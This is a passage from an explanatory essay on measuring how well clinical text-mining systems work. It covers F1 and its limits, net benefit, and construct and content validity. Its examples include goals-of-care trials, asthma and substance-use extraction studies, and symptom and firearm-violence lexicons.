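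The 92.6% is also uncertain, because the validation sample had only 54 patients with a discussion. Its approximate 95% confidence interval is 82% to 98%. Even at 82%, the detectable difference would be only a little over 6 points, so the decision to use the procedure was sound.

The figure of 3,000 hours is based on people reading every note to the end of the 30 days. If they too had stopped at the first discussion, they would have needed about 2,000 hours. The team also spent 491 hours labelling notes for training and validation, and more than 500 hours on software development. For a single trial the method therefore roughly halved the work, and larger savings depend on using the model again.

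In the trial, Curtis and colleagues found documented discussions for 34.5% of patients in the guide arm and 30.4% in the control arm, an adjusted difference of 4.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 7.8). If they had relied on the model alone at its best F1, the measured difference would have been about 3.2 points on average, with an interval from roughly −0.6 to 6.9. That interval includes zero, so the result would probably not have been statistically significant.

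A team starting today would probably not train a BERT model. *Assessment of a zero-shot large language model* compares the trained model with Llama 3.3, a general language model given instructions but no labelled examples. Both reached an F1 of 0.83 on 617 patients. With the general model, a team doesn't need to label training notes, but it must still label a validation sample. Human review is still part of the method. *A modular pipeline for natural language processing-screened human abstraction* (2026) describes a second trial, also with 617 patients, in which the team set the threshold for nearly 100% sensitivity. Reviewers read 3,509 passages in 27.9 hours.

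*The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* (Aggarwal and Bhatt, 2026) describes an evaluation based on DELIVER, a heart failure trial in which an expert committee had judged 1,597 possible events. Software agreed with the committee in 83% of cases, and agreement rose to 91% when people took over the 16% of cases that the software marked as uncertain. The estimated effect of the drug hardly depended on who had judged the events, with a hazard ratio of 0.76 by one method and 0.77 by the other. This comparison is more informative than an F1 for deciding whether software can replace the committee, because the purpose of the trial is to estimate the drug's effect.

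### When errors differ between the arms

The formula for the reported difference assumes equal error rates in both arms. If the rates differ, misclassification can produce an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose that 33.5% of patients in each arm have a discussion, but the system detects 82.5% of these patients in the control arm and 90% in the guide arm. With equal specificity, the reported difference will be 2.5 points in favour of the guide, even though the guide had no effect.

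Lee and colleagues consider such bias less likely in a randomised trial than in an observational study, because randomisation balances patients' characteristics between the arms. That is a good argument about age or ethnicity, but it doesn't cover changes that the intervention itself causes. Clinicians who received the guide may have borrowed its wording when they wrote their notes. The model's training notes came from a pilot of a similar guide, so it may have been better at recognising that wording.

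Human review protects the comparison between arms against unequal rates of false positives, but not against unequal rates of missed discussions. If the screening step had a sensitivity of 95% in the guide arm and 90% in the control arm, the difference would add about 1.7 percentage points to the apparent effect, a large part of the 4.1 that the trial found. Nothing indicates that this happened. To rule it out, people would have to read the complete notes of a random sample of patients from each arm, and a sample with 54 positive patients is too small to detect a five-point difference in sensitivity.

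A model's sensitivity may also differ between groups of patients. Curtis and colleagues found that the guide raised documented discussions by 10.2 points among patients from racial or ethnic minorities and by 1.6 points among non-Hispanic White patients. If the model missed more discussions in one group, but at the same rate in both arms, the measured effect in that group would shrink in proportion. Sensitivity would have to be about six times higher in one group than in the other to explain the difference in effects, which is implausible. But in an observational study that simply compared how often each group had a discussion, lower sensitivity in one group would look like worse care.

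### The same system at a different prevalence

At another threshold that Lee and colleagues report, the model had 79.4% sensitivity and 91.0% specificity for patients. The table applies these figures to 1,000 patients at several levels of prevalence, the share of patients who have the outcome.

| Prevalence | True positives | False positives | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 286 | 58 | 83% | 0.81 |
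| 20% | 159 | 72 | 69% | 0.74 |
| 10% | 79 | 81 | 50% | 0.61 |
| 5% | 40 | 86 | 32% | 0.45 |

F1 falls by almost half even though the system's error rates stay the same. In practice, sensitivity and specificity may change too, since a hospital with fewer discussions may document them differently. But a difference in prevalence alone is enough to make F1 scores from two hospitals incomparable.

When the study team scored single notes instead of patients at a similar threshold, the model's sensitivity (79.9%) and specificity (94.5%) were both higher than at the patient level. But its F1 was lower, at 0.73, because only 12% of notes contained a discussion, whereas 36% of patients had one.

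However, a low F1 at low prevalence sometimes reflects a real problem. The factor that shrinks a difference between trial arms is 0.704 in every row of the table because it doesn't depend on prevalence. But false positives add a lot of chance variation when they make up most of the flagged patients. In a trial of the same size where 5% of the control arm has the outcome, the smallest detectable difference would about double, from 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points. At a prevalence near 36%, it grows by only about 40%.

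### Net benefit

When a system's output leads to action on individual patients, what matters is the balance between the help it brings to some and the harm or waste it causes for others. F1 gives false positives and missed cases equal weight, whatever their consequences. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, recommend a measure called net benefit, which requires the user to state how bad a false positive is:

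net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, n is the number of patients, and t is the decision threshold, the lowest probability of disease at which acting is worthwhile. Suppose a hospital wants a nurse to phone patients who may be depressed, and would accept up to ten calls for each depressed patient reached. Then t is 10%, and t/(1 − t) is 1/9, so nine wasted calls cancel out one useful call.

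In this invented example, two systems screen 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are depressed. The last column shows what would happen if the nurse phoned everyone.

| | System A | System B | Phone everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 60 | 90 | 100 |
| False positives | 20 | 150 | 900 |
| Missed cases | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| Net benefit at t = 10% | 0.058 | 0.073 | 0.000 |
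| Net benefit at t = 50% | 0.040 | −0.060 | −0.800 |

System A has the higher F1, but system B is the better choice for phone calls. System B's net benefit of 0.073 is equivalent to finding 73 depressed patients per 1,000 with no wasted calls. If the hospital instead wants to enter the diagnosis in the record automatically, and thinks a wrong entry does as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold t is 50%. System B is then worse than no system, although its F1 is still 0.53. The ranking of the two systems changes at a threshold of about 19%.

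A published example about prostate cancer has the same pattern. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* compares a biopsy for every man with raised PSA, a blood marker, with using a further marker to decide who needs one. Of every 100 men, 25 have high-grade cancer. Using the further marker would avoid 25 of the 75 unnecessary biopsies but miss three of the cancers. F1 is higher with the further marker, at 0.45 compared with 0.40. At a threshold of 10%, net benefit is slightly higher with a biopsy for everyone, at 16.7% compared with 16.4%.

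Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 performance measures against two requirements. A measure should not, on average, score incorrect probabilities above the correct ones, and it should either leave out the consequences of errors entirely or account for them properly. F1 was the only measure that failed both. Their case study shows the first failure. ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, had an F1 of 0.82 at a 10% threshold, the same as the goals-of-care model's best. However, it underestimated the risk, and when the team corrected its probabilities, F1 got worse. The correction moved more women above the threshold, which caught more cancers but also produced more false alarms. This was a worthwhile trade-off because a missed cancer was counted as nine times worse than unnecessary advanced surgery, but F1 doesn't take that difference into account.

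The main objection to net benefit is that somebody has to choose t, and reasonable people will disagree. For ADNEX, clinicians from several countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%. The usual response is to plot net benefit over the whole range as a decision curve. If one system is best throughout, the disagreement doesn't affect the choice. If the curves cross, as they would for systems A and B, the choice depends on a judgement about harm that is not visible in a single F1. Net benefit also assumes that the labels are right and that acting on a true positive helps the patient. Only a trial of the phone calls could establish that they help.

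## Construct validity: testing a measure that has no accepted criterion

Calculating F1 or net benefit requires labels accepted as correct. No such labels exist for much of what hospitals want to learn from notes, such as how much pain a patient is in or whether a patient has a drinking problem. Even two psychiatrists who interview the same patient may disagree. Researchers can still check whether a system's scores follow the pattern expected if it measures the right thing. Two recent studies, one of asthma and one of substance use, tried this on large sets of records.

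### Cronbach and Meehl's argument

Cronbach and Meehl argued in 1955 that researchers need construct validation whenever they accept no criterion or defined range of test content as an adequate definition of what they want to measure. Otherwise they would have to check each criterion against a better one, without end. In one of their examples, a psychiatrist rates patients for "compulsive rigidity" and a psychologist notes whether the same patients count the dots in a drawing. The psychiatrist rates one easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. Straightening a blotter is no better a sign of rigidity than counting dots, so there is no reason to use the psychiatrist's rating as the criterion for judging the dot test. If the two agree, they probably reflect something in common. An annotator who decides from a few phrases that a patient is depressed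 is in much the same position as the psychiatrist.

Cronbach and Meehl put a theory in place of the criterion. To say what a construct is, in their account, is to state the laws in which it occurs, and they call the whole set of laws a nomological network. Some laws relate constructs to each other, and others relate them to things that people can observe. At least some must involve observations, or no result could ever count against the theory. An invented network for pain might contain these statements:

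- Patients have more pain the day after a major operation than three months later.
- Pain disturbs sleep.
- Effective painkillers reduce pain.
- Pain has nothing to do with blood group.
- Patients in more pain tend to tell staff, who tend to write it down.

The last statement connects pain to notes. Combined with the claim that a program's score measures pain, it turns the other statements into predictions about scores. For instance, scores should be higher in notes from the day after an operation and should not differ between blood groups. Cronbach and Meehl gave more weight to successful predictions of very different kinds, because a rival explanation that fits one of them is unlikely to fit them all. They admitted that psychologists' networks were sketchy. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have since followed their advice to quantify construct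 validity with such networks, and concludes that the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

Failed predictions are harder to interpret. Suppose a hospital starts giving nerve blocks after knee operations and the pain score from the notes doesn't fall. The score may not measure pain. The theory may be wrong, perhaps because the block wears off before the pain peaks. Or the study may not have tested the theory properly, perhaps because doctors pasted the previous day's text into the new note. Cronbach and Meehl allow all three explanations, and the result alone doesn't show which is correct. A developer who trusts the program may revise the theory, but must then collect fresh data, since a theory adjusted to fit one set of results will fit them whether or not it is true. For people who only want to use the score, Cronbach and Meehl put the burden of proof on the test.

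Their account also explains how a measure can become more trustworthy than the criterion it was first checked against. People first judged temperature by touch. Thermometer readings agreed roughly with touch but gave more regular results (samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading), and nobody now corrects a thermometer because it disagrees with touch. A text system could likewise start by agreeing with diagnosis codes and become more trustworthy than they are, if its output relates more regularly to other facts about the patients.

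### Convergent, discriminant and known-groups tests

A known-groups test compares groups that the theory predicts will differ. Cronbach and Meehl cite a scale of attitudes toward the church, which Thurstone and Chave validated by showing that church members and people who didn't attend scored differently. Some people attend without conviction, so attendance was not the criterion, but equal scores would still have cast serious doubt on the scale. A near-perfect match between scores and attendance would also have been suspicious, because the theory predicts that the groups overlap. For the same reason, a depression score that separated psychiatric from surgical patients almost perfectly would probably reflect the type of note.

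Convergent and discriminant tests use correlations. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) showed why a researcher needs both tests, and why a study must include at least two traits and two methods. They argued that every score reflects both the trait and the method that produced it, so if two scores from the same method correlate, the traits may be related or the method may have affected both scores.

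In this invented example, a program scores patients' notes for pain, low mood and breathlessness, and the patients fill in a questionnaire about all three that same week. Bold figures are correlations between two measures of the same trait. Figures in brackets are reliabilities, the correlation of each measure with a repeat of itself.

| | Notes: pain | Notes: mood | Notes: breath | Quest.: pain | Quest.: mood | Quest.: breath |
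|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes: pain | (0.88) | | | | | |
| Notes: mood | 0.58 | (0.84) | | | | |
| Notes: breath | 0.48 | 0.51 | (0.90) | | | |
| Quest.: pain | **0.45** | 0.22 | 0.10 | (0.90) | | |
| Quest.: mood | 0.20 | **0.40** | 0.14 | 0.35 | (0.88) | |
| Quest.: breath | 0.12 | 0.15 | **0.50** | 0.20 | 0.25 | (0.89) |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements for such a matrix:

1. Two measures of the same trait should correlate substantially. The bold figures run from 0.40 to 0.50, which is reasonable convergent evidence.
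2. Those correlations should be higher than any between different traits measured by different methods. For pain, 0.45 is well above the range of 0.10 to 0.22.
3. A measure should correlate more with another measure of its own trait than with other traits measured by its own method. The program fails here. Its pain score correlates 0.45 with the pain questionnaire but 0.58 with its own score for low mood.
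4. The traits should be related in the same pattern whatever the method. They are, since pain and mood are always the closest pair and pain and breathlessness the least close.

The failure suggests that something besides the patients' symptoms affects all three of the program's scores. It is probably the doctor's thoroughness, because a doctor who writes long notes will mention more symptoms of every kind. A researcher who had only the notes would find a correlation of 0.58 between pain and low mood and conclude that they are closely linked, but the correlation in the patients' own answers is 0.35.

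Campbell and Fiske found that most published measures failed the third requirement. In 1930s data on schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. A measure can also fail by correlating too highly with measures of something else. The subtests of one social intelligence test correlated 0.23 to 0.31 with each other and 0.29 to 0.48 with subtests of general mental alertness, so they gave no evidence of a separate social ability.

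On this view, reliability is agreement between very similar methods and validity is agreement between very different ones, so the difference is a matter of degree. Two programs that read the same notes are similar methods, so their agreement is better evidence of reliability than of validity. Comparing a program's output with patients' own answers, blood tests or pharmacy records is a more demanding test.

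Few developers of text measures have tested them this thoroughly. Low and colleagues cite a model that detects paranoia in text. Its scores were stable on retest, correlated positively with clinicians' ratings of paranoia, and correlated negatively with measures of anxiety and depression. The positive correlation is convergent evidence. The negative correlations show that the model isn't simply detecting distress, but they support its validity only if the theory of paranoia predicts them. Many people with paranoia are also anxious, so a theory could well predict a positive correlation with anxiety.

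### The Mayo Clinic asthma algorithm

In *Application of a natural language processing algorithm to early asthma ascertainment*, Wi, Pongdee and colleagues (2025) took a program that the Mayo Clinic had developed for children's records and tested it on the records of 1,898 adults from three earlier studies. The program uses rules to apply a fixed set of asthma criteria to the notes. A patient counts as a case if a doctor has diagnosed asthma, or if the notes record a suitable combination of cough, wheeze and breathlessness that comes and goes. In the earlier studies, people had reviewed the charts by the same criteria.

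The chart reviewers identified 97 cases and the program identified 98, with 89 in common, for a kappa of 0.91. This is criterion evidence, and it probably favors the program slightly, because specialists re-reviewed only the disagreements. For construct validity, Wi and colleagues tested whether asthma status was related to known risk factors. They report odds ratios, the odds of having the risk factor among people with asthma divided by the odds among everyone else. Of the program's 98 cases, 18 had a history of allergic rhinitis (the group of conditions that includes hay fever), compared with 195 of the other 1,800 people. The odds ratio is therefore (18/80) / (195/1,605), or 1.9.

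| Risk factor | Odds ratio by program (95% interval) | Odds ratio by chart review (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Allergic rhinitis | 1.9 (1.1–3.2) | 2.0 (1.2–3.4) |
| Eczema | 2.6 (1.7–4.0) | 2.6 (1.7–3.9) |
| Male sex | 0.8 (0.5–1.5) | 0.8 (0.5–1.2) |
| Current smoker, compared with never | 1.4 (0.8–2.6) | 1.4 (0.7–2.4) |

Wi and colleagues take the similarity of the two columns as support for the program's construct validity, but the columns could hardly have differed much, because over 90% of the cases in each are the same people. Even if all nine patients whom only the program identified were mistakes, with no more allergic rhinitis or eczema than anyone else, the program's expected odds ratios would be about 1.9 and 2.4, well inside the published intervals. Because the comparison would come out about the same whether those nine cases were right or wrong, it adds almost no evidence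 beyond the kappa.

Each column alone provides some evidence, but more about the criteria than about the program. People who meet the criteria have more allergic disease, as the theory of asthma predicts. This supports the assumption that the labels mean asthma, an assumption that agreement with chart review can't test.

Part of this support could be circular, because a history of hay fever or infantile eczema is on the list of asthma criteria. As written, however, that list only separates "definite" from "probable" asthma, and the study counted both as cases, so the two items should not have affected who counted. They would have in a study of definite cases only. Eczema could still have had an indirect effect, because a doctor's diagnosis is enough to make someone a case, and doctors may be more likely to diagnose asthma in a wheezing patient who has eczema.

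Another explanation is that people who see doctors often have more conditions of every kind in their records. The study included no discriminant test that could rule this out, such as testing for an association between asthma and a condition with no known link to it, like a hernia. If people with asthma also had twice the odds of a recorded hernia, frequent visits would be a better explanation for the eczema result than allergy.

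The study found no significant association with sex, race or smoking, although Wi and colleagues list all three among the known risk factors. They suggest that the study had too little power or an unusual cohort, which in Cronbach and Meehl's terms attributes the result to a flaw in the design. That is reasonable for sex and race, since the odds ratio for men is in the expected direction and only 16 of the 1,898 people were Black. It is less convincing for smoking, because under the criteria being a nonsmoker is a sign of definite asthma, while the analysis treats smoking as a risk factor. Wi and colleagues don't state which direction they predicted, so it is hard to say what result would have counted against the program.

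Wi and colleagues also retested the program on 100 adults after the clinic changed its record system in 2018. They describe the results as consistent with the earlier ones, but specificity fell from 99% to 88%. The published percentages imply that about 26 of the 100 people did not have asthma and that the program wrongly flagged three of them, so the estimate is very imprecise. If specificity were 88% and 5% of adults had asthma, as in the main sample, about seven in ten of the program's flags would be wrong.

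A stronger test would focus on the patients about whom the program and the reviewers disagree. It would compare those whom only the program classified as having asthma with those whom only the reviewers did, to find out which group more closely resembles people with asthma. Wi and colleagues had only 17 patients with conflicting classifications, too few for this comparison.

### The Veterans Affairs study of substance use

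Mahbub, Dams and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Stage Validation Framework for Trustworthy Large-scale Clinical Information Extraction*, had data on thousands of such patients. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model, to extract diagnoses of substance use disorder from 919,783 notes at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The notes covered 178,467 patients, who each had at least one diagnosis code for a substance use disorder in January 2023.

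Such work usually uses diagnosis codes as the reference standard, but the team had good reasons not to assume the codes were correct. Coding rules restrict what doctors can enter for uncertain or untreated conditions, some doctors lack expertise in addiction, and some avoid the diagnosis because of stigma.

The team first removed extractions that looked like errors. Simple phrase rules rejected 81,368 of the 622,551 extractions (13%), for example because they contained "denies" or "rule out". A grounding filter then checked whether the note supported each remaining extraction. It used a language model to convert the extraction and every stretch of the note of the same length into vectors, and rejected the extraction if its highest similarity to any stretch was below 0.65. This removed another 9,457 (1.5%), including some diagnoses that Llama had invented for nearly empty notes, such as "see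 admission note". The filter can catch inventions, but it can't distinguish a current diagnosis from an old one or from a line in a template.

In 80,006 notes, Llama had extracted a diagnosis that had no matching code. To check these extractions, the team had a second model, gpt-oss-20b, act as a judge, reading each note and accepting or correcting Llama's extraction. Against the judge's answers, Llama had an F1 of 0.80. A clinical psychologist then reviewed 100 of the notes and agreed with the judge on 88% of the uncoded extractions. On those 100 notes, Llama's F1 was 0.82 against the judge and 0.78 against the psychologist, so the judge was slightly lenient. Like any check against the notes, this is only indirect evidence about the patients.

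In the one test that used information from outside the notes, the team checked whether the extracted diagnoses predicted who would attend specialist care for substance use between February and April 2023. About 29% of patients attended. The team acknowledges that attendance also depends on referral and access to care. It therefore doesn't define a substance use disorder, and the result is evidence of construct validity.

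Mahbub and colleagues fitted simple regression models to the codes, the extracted text, or both, and compared the models by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who attended has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who didn't, so guessing gives 0.50.

| Group | Patients | AUC from codes | AUC from extracted text |
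|---|---|---|---|
| All patients, all substances | 178,467 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Codes and text agree about alcohol | 144,867 | below 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Alcohol disorder in the text but not coded | 7,014 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The bottom row is weaker evidence for the text than it looks, because the way the group was defined guaranteed that the codes would score 0.50. None of those 7,014 patients had an alcohol code, so the codes gave them all the same prediction. If the team had entered the text as a yes/no flag for an extracted alcohol diagnosis, it would also have scored 0.50, because every patient in the group had one.

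The text scored 0.67 because the team entered it as words. They used TF-IDF, which weights each word by how often it appears in a patient's extractions and how rare it is in other patients'. The regression could therefore distinguish "severe" from "mild" and use "remission" as a predictor. This shows that the wording of the extractions carries information about later care, but not that the 7,014 patients had an alcohol disorder.

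The main comparison has the same weakness. The codes entered the regression as yes/no flags for ten groups of substances, while the extracted text kept its full wording, so the gain from 0.76 to 0.80 could come from more accurate diagnoses, more detail about the same diagnoses, or both. Mahbub and colleagues themselves suggest that the finer detail helped. The source of the gain doesn't matter to a hospital that wants to predict who will attend specialist care, but it matters for counting people with alcohol disorders, because detail about severity doesn't correct a wrong diagnosis. A fairer test would turn the extractions into the same ten flags, or give the codes their full detail, which includes remission. Low and colleagues also warn that words selected by TF-IDF may be specific to one dataset.

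Using both sources together raised the AUC to 0.84. The codes evidently contain information that the extractions lack, because adding them to the text should not have helped if they were just an incomplete copy of the notes.

The middle row is hard to interpret. Mahbub and colleagues describe this group of 144,867 as patients with both an alcohol code and an extracted alcohol diagnosis, but only 55.4% of all patients, or about 98,900, had an alcohol code. The group probably also includes patients for whom both sources indicated no alcohol disorder. If so, the task was easier for this group than for the one in the bottom row, because the text could be used to separate people with an alcohol disorder from people without one, and the similar AUCs of 0.70 and 0.67 aren't directly comparable.

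Attendance rates are better evidence for the extractions because they don't depend on wording. Of the patients with an alcohol disorder in the text but no code, 32% later attended specialist care. The published figures imply a rate of 17% among the 26,586 patients who belong to neither alcohol group. If the middle group does include patients with no alcohol disorder in either source, these 26,586 have an alcohol code but no alcohol disorder in the text. In that case, the text predicts attendance better than the code when the two disagree.

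However, every patient in the study had some substance code, so those without an alcohol code must have had one for another substance. Some of the 32% may have attended because of opioids, for example, whether or not they also had an alcohol disorder. This selection also excluded patients with no substance code at all, the group that doctors' reluctance to record a stigmatising diagnosis would affect most.

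### The causal objection

The evidence in both studies consists of associations. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, argue that validity should not be based on associations. They define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores.

Borsboom's doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, makes an earlier version of the argument with everyday examples. The loudness of thunder may correlate perfectly with the intensity of lightning, since both depend on the same discharge and its distance from the observer, but a device that measures one does not measure the other. Height and weight correlate at about 0.80, but bathroom scales do not measure height. Similarly, a serious injury causes both pain and a long admission note, so note length could correlate with pain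 even if pain had no effect on note length.

Borsboom also argues that psychological networks are too loose to identify a construct. General distress, for example, would satisfy most of the invented network for pain, because it too is worse just after an operation, disturbs sleep and is unrelated to blood group.

If validity means that the attribute causes the score, the most direct test is to change the attribute and see whether the score changes. For a pain score, researchers could randomise patients to a nerve block or a placebo and compare the scores the program gives the patients' notes. The staff who write the notes must not know who received the block, or they may record the relief they expect. An easier experiment is to edit the notes, for example by changing "severe pain" to "mild pain", and run the program again. This tests whether the program responds to the text, but much of the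 uncertainty is about whether the notes reflect changes in the patient's pain.

The 1955 paper is less vulnerable to this objection than its reputation suggests. Cronbach and Meehl asked which constructs "account for variance in test performance", which is close to a causal question, and they listed experiments among the relevant evidence. In one of their examples, a test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves pupils' scores but not their schoolwork. Borsboom accepts that experiments are not always possible and that correlations can be evidence of causes. Researchers could not ethically give people an alcohol disorder to see what their doctors wrote, for example. The two sides therefore disagree more about what the word "validity" means than about which studies to run.

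Kane resisted the causal definition because causal claims are difficult to establish. That is a good reason to be cautious about whether a particular score is valid, but a weaker reason to leave causation out of the definition, since people who use a pain score assume that pain affects it.

A more serious problem is that the definition doesn't allow for degrees of validity. Borsboom accepts this, and leaves how well a test measures its attribute to other parts of psychometrics. But severe pain probably makes doctors write a little more. If so, a word count would qualify as a valid measure of pain. Someone choosing between two programs needs to know how much of the variation in each score comes from pain and how much from other sources. Campbell and Fiske's matrix gives at least a rough answer.

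Some diagnoses may also fail the requirement that the attribute exist. Under the current American criteria, a patient with at least two of eleven symptoms has a substance use disorder, so two patients with the same diagnosis may have no symptoms in common. It is not obvious that a single attribute causes what doctors write about both of them.

### Documentation habits as a rival explanation

Whatever one thinks of the definition, the causal view directs attention to the other things that affect a score. For clinical text, the most important is how doctors write. Doctors differ in how much detail they record, some clinics use templates that list every symptom, and many doctors copy old text forward, so two equally ill patients can get different scores. In the VA study, most of the disagreements between the judge and Llama arose because Llama had counted a template or a patient-reported history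 as a diagnosis, or had inferred a diagnosis from a phrase such as "heavy drinker".

Differences in writing habits are a problem because they may also be related to the outcome. Random differences would only add noise. Suppose 500 patients attend a specialist addiction clinic in January and 500 attend general clinics. Specialists usually write out the diagnosis, while general doctors seldom do. The specialists' patients are also more likely to attend specialist care in the following months, because they are already in treatment.

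| Clinic in January | Attended later, diagnosis in notes | Attended later, no diagnosis in notes |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 240 of 400 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| General | 20 of 100 (20%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |
| All patients | 260 of 500 (52%) | 140 of 500 (28%) |

Within each clinic, the extracted diagnosis does not predict later attendance. In the combined data, it appears to nearly double the chance of attendance and would have an AUC of about 0.63. A model that also used the wording might do better still, because specialists are more likely to write phrases such as "severe, in early remission", which would then identify the clinic.

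This could explain part of the VA result. Mahbub and colleagues do not report excluding patients who were already in specialist care in January, or comparing patients within clinics, though both checks would be easy to run on the same data. Specialists presumably also code more fully, so the codes may have benefited from specialists' habits too. It is therefore unclear how much these checks would change the comparison between codes and text.

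Researchers can also measure doctors' note-writing habits directly. Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that if a test of creativity correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, then at least 16% of the test's reliable variance (0.40 squared) has nothing to do with creativity. The same calculation works for a pain score. For each patient, a researcher can take the average length of the notes that the patient's doctor writes about other patients, which can't depend on this patient's pain. If that average correlated 0.40 with the pain score, at least 16% of the score's reliable variance would come from something other than pain, provided that the doctors see similar patients.

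Hospitals sometimes run a version of Borsboom's experiment by accident. When a hospital introduces a new template or record system, as the Mayo Clinic did in 2018, doctors' writing changes within days while the health of the local population stays the same. If the average pain score jumps that week, the new template is the most likely cause. A steady average would suggest that the template does not affect the scores, but it would not show whether differences between individual doctors do.

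## Content validity: whether a lexicon or model covers the concept

A measure that is too narrow, such as a depression classifier that responds only to words for sadness, can still correlate well with a questionnaire if it misses only a minority of patients. Content validation checks for such omissions directly by comparing the words a system responds to with the ways people express the concept.

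The procedure is easiest to follow for a lexicon, because anyone can read the list. A team defines the concept, gathers terms for it, asks judges to rate the terms, and then looks for what is missing.

### Deciding what the concept includes

According to *Assessing the use of unstructured electronic health record data*, diagnosis codes for firearm violence cover little beyond acute bodily trauma. They leave out people who witnessed a shooting or lost a relative to one, although these experiences also affect health. A research team at OCHIN, a US network of community health centres, sought to identify these people from clinical notes. In *Identifying Firearm Violence Exposure in Primary Care Clinical Notes*, Carwright, Biel and colleagues (2025) count witnessing a shooting, being threatened with a firearm and losing a loved one as secondary exposure. In *Engaging Stakeholders With Professional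 or Lived Experience*, another paper from the project, Cook, Biel and colleagues (2025) restrict the concept to weapons that use powder to fire, which excludes BB guns. Researchers need such definitions to decide whether terms like "funeral" or "BB" belong in the lexicon.

Some boundary problems appear only when people start to label notes. Koleck, Tatonetti and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Symptom Information in Clinical Notes Using Natural Language Processing*, built vocabularies for five symptoms: constipation, depressed mood, disturbed sleep, fatigue and palpitations. Two nurses who labelled the test notes disagreed about whether a laxative prescription meant the patient was constipated, and whether cardioversion, a procedure that resets the heart's rhythm, implied palpitations. For palpitations they agreed on 94.0% of notes, but their kappa was only 0.38. The team eventually decided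 that a note had to mention the symptom itself to count.

Concepts can also overlap. In the lists that Koleck and colleagues started from, "lethargic" and "lethargy" appear under both depressed mood and fatigue. A note containing either word would count as evidence of both symptoms, so a correlation between them would partly reflect the overlap between the lists. The list for depressed mood also contains "stuporous", which in a hospital note is more likely to describe a patient who is barely conscious.

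### Gathering terms

Koleck and colleagues took their starting terms from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which links many medical vocabularies. Nurse scientists could then add or remove terms. The final lists ranged from 12 terms for palpitations to 108 for depressed mood.

To find more terms, the team used NimbleMiner, a free program that learns a vector for each word or short phrase from the words around it, so that terms used in similar contexts have similar vectors. They ran it on 5.5 million notes written in 2016 at Columbia University Irving Medical Center and on 94,017 abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research. The program listed the 50 most similar terms for each starting term. Two reviewers accepted or rejected each one, fed the accepted terms back in, and repeated this until nothing new appeared. A third person settled disagreements.

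Of the three sources, the UMLS supplied formal terms such as "vesperal insomnia". The notes were included for clinical jargon and are the likely origin of abbreviations such as "palps" and misspellings such as "palipations". The abstracts were meant to supply standard synonyms from the scientific literature. Koleck and colleagues give one combined count for the notes and abstracts, so it is unclear whether the abstracts were worth adding.

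Together the two added between 56 terms (for constipation) and 610 (for depressed mood). Palpitations gained the most relative to its starting list, with 143 new terms added to the original 12. Koleck and colleagues write that constipation had the largest increase, but their counts show otherwise. The increases overstate the gain in coverage, because some of the new terms for palpitations were phrases such as "dizziness palpitations" and "palpitations holter monitor", which a search for "palpitations" would find anyway.

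Jackson, Patel and colleagues (2018), in *Knowledge discovery for Deep Phenotyping serious mental illness*, better measured what standard vocabularies leave out. They applied a similar method to 11.7 million documents about 20,472 patients of a London mental health service, and experts sorted the results into concepts. Of the 235 concepts that seemed clinically relevant, 106 (45%) had no counterpart in SNOMED CT, one of the largest medical vocabularies. Another 53 were new ways of expressing concepts that it did contain. The team examined only the groups of terms that were richest in 38 well-known symptoms, so they would have missed an unfamiliar symptom that staff describe in quite different language.

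A lexicon that covers a concept well in one kind of text may cover it badly in another. The sentiment lexicons tested in *Using General-purpose Sentiment Lexicons for Suicide Risk Assessment in Electronic Health Records* gave no positive or negative value to "overdose" or to "dsh", an abbreviation for deliberate self-harm. Coverage also depends on the writer's age. *Identifying Suicide-Related Language in Smartphone Keyboard Entries Among High-Risk Adolescents* describes a lexicon written for teenagers' messages and web searches. On 171,468 labelled entries, this lexicon identified suicide-related text better than lexicons not designed for young people, and better than language models that had seen a few examples.

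### What a stakeholder committee added

Vocabularies and notes contain only what professionals have written. To find other terms for firearm violence, Cook and colleagues recruited a committee of 12 people. Five were community advocates or patients with lived experience, and the others were a physician, two clinician researchers, two clinical informaticists and two data scientists. The committee read the research team's list of 19 terms and suggested 35 more.

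The team then searched for the new terms in the notes of 7.1 million patients. Of the 35 terms, 27 appeared at least once. A team member read up to 30 randomly chosen notes for each term, 585 in all, and found five that might indicate exposure. On closer reading, the team rejected two of them, one in which a patient had threatened somebody with a metal pole and one in which the weapon was a broken BB gun. This left three notes and two useful terms, "buckshot" and "firing".

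Most of the failed suggestions were slang, such as "gat", "strap", "heater" and "burner". People who live with gun violence may well use these words, but clinicians seem to translate them when writing notes. Words like "strap" and "iron" also have ordinary meanings that would make the few relevant notes hard to find. If none of 30 random notes containing a term is relevant, the true share of relevant notes could still be almost 10%. For a common word, that might be a lot of patients, but a term that is wrong nine times out of ten is of little use without other words to narrow the search.

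Cook and colleagues conclude that consulting varied stakeholders is an important way to reduce bias in the data. Their evidence for this is thin with respect to vocabulary, because it consists of only two terms and three notes. They also don't report who suggested which term, so the two successful terms can't be credited to lived experience in particular. A stakeholder committee might contribute more by helping a team with the first step, deciding which experiences count as exposure, or by helping to build a lexicon for messages that patients write themselves.

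### Expert ratings and the content validity index

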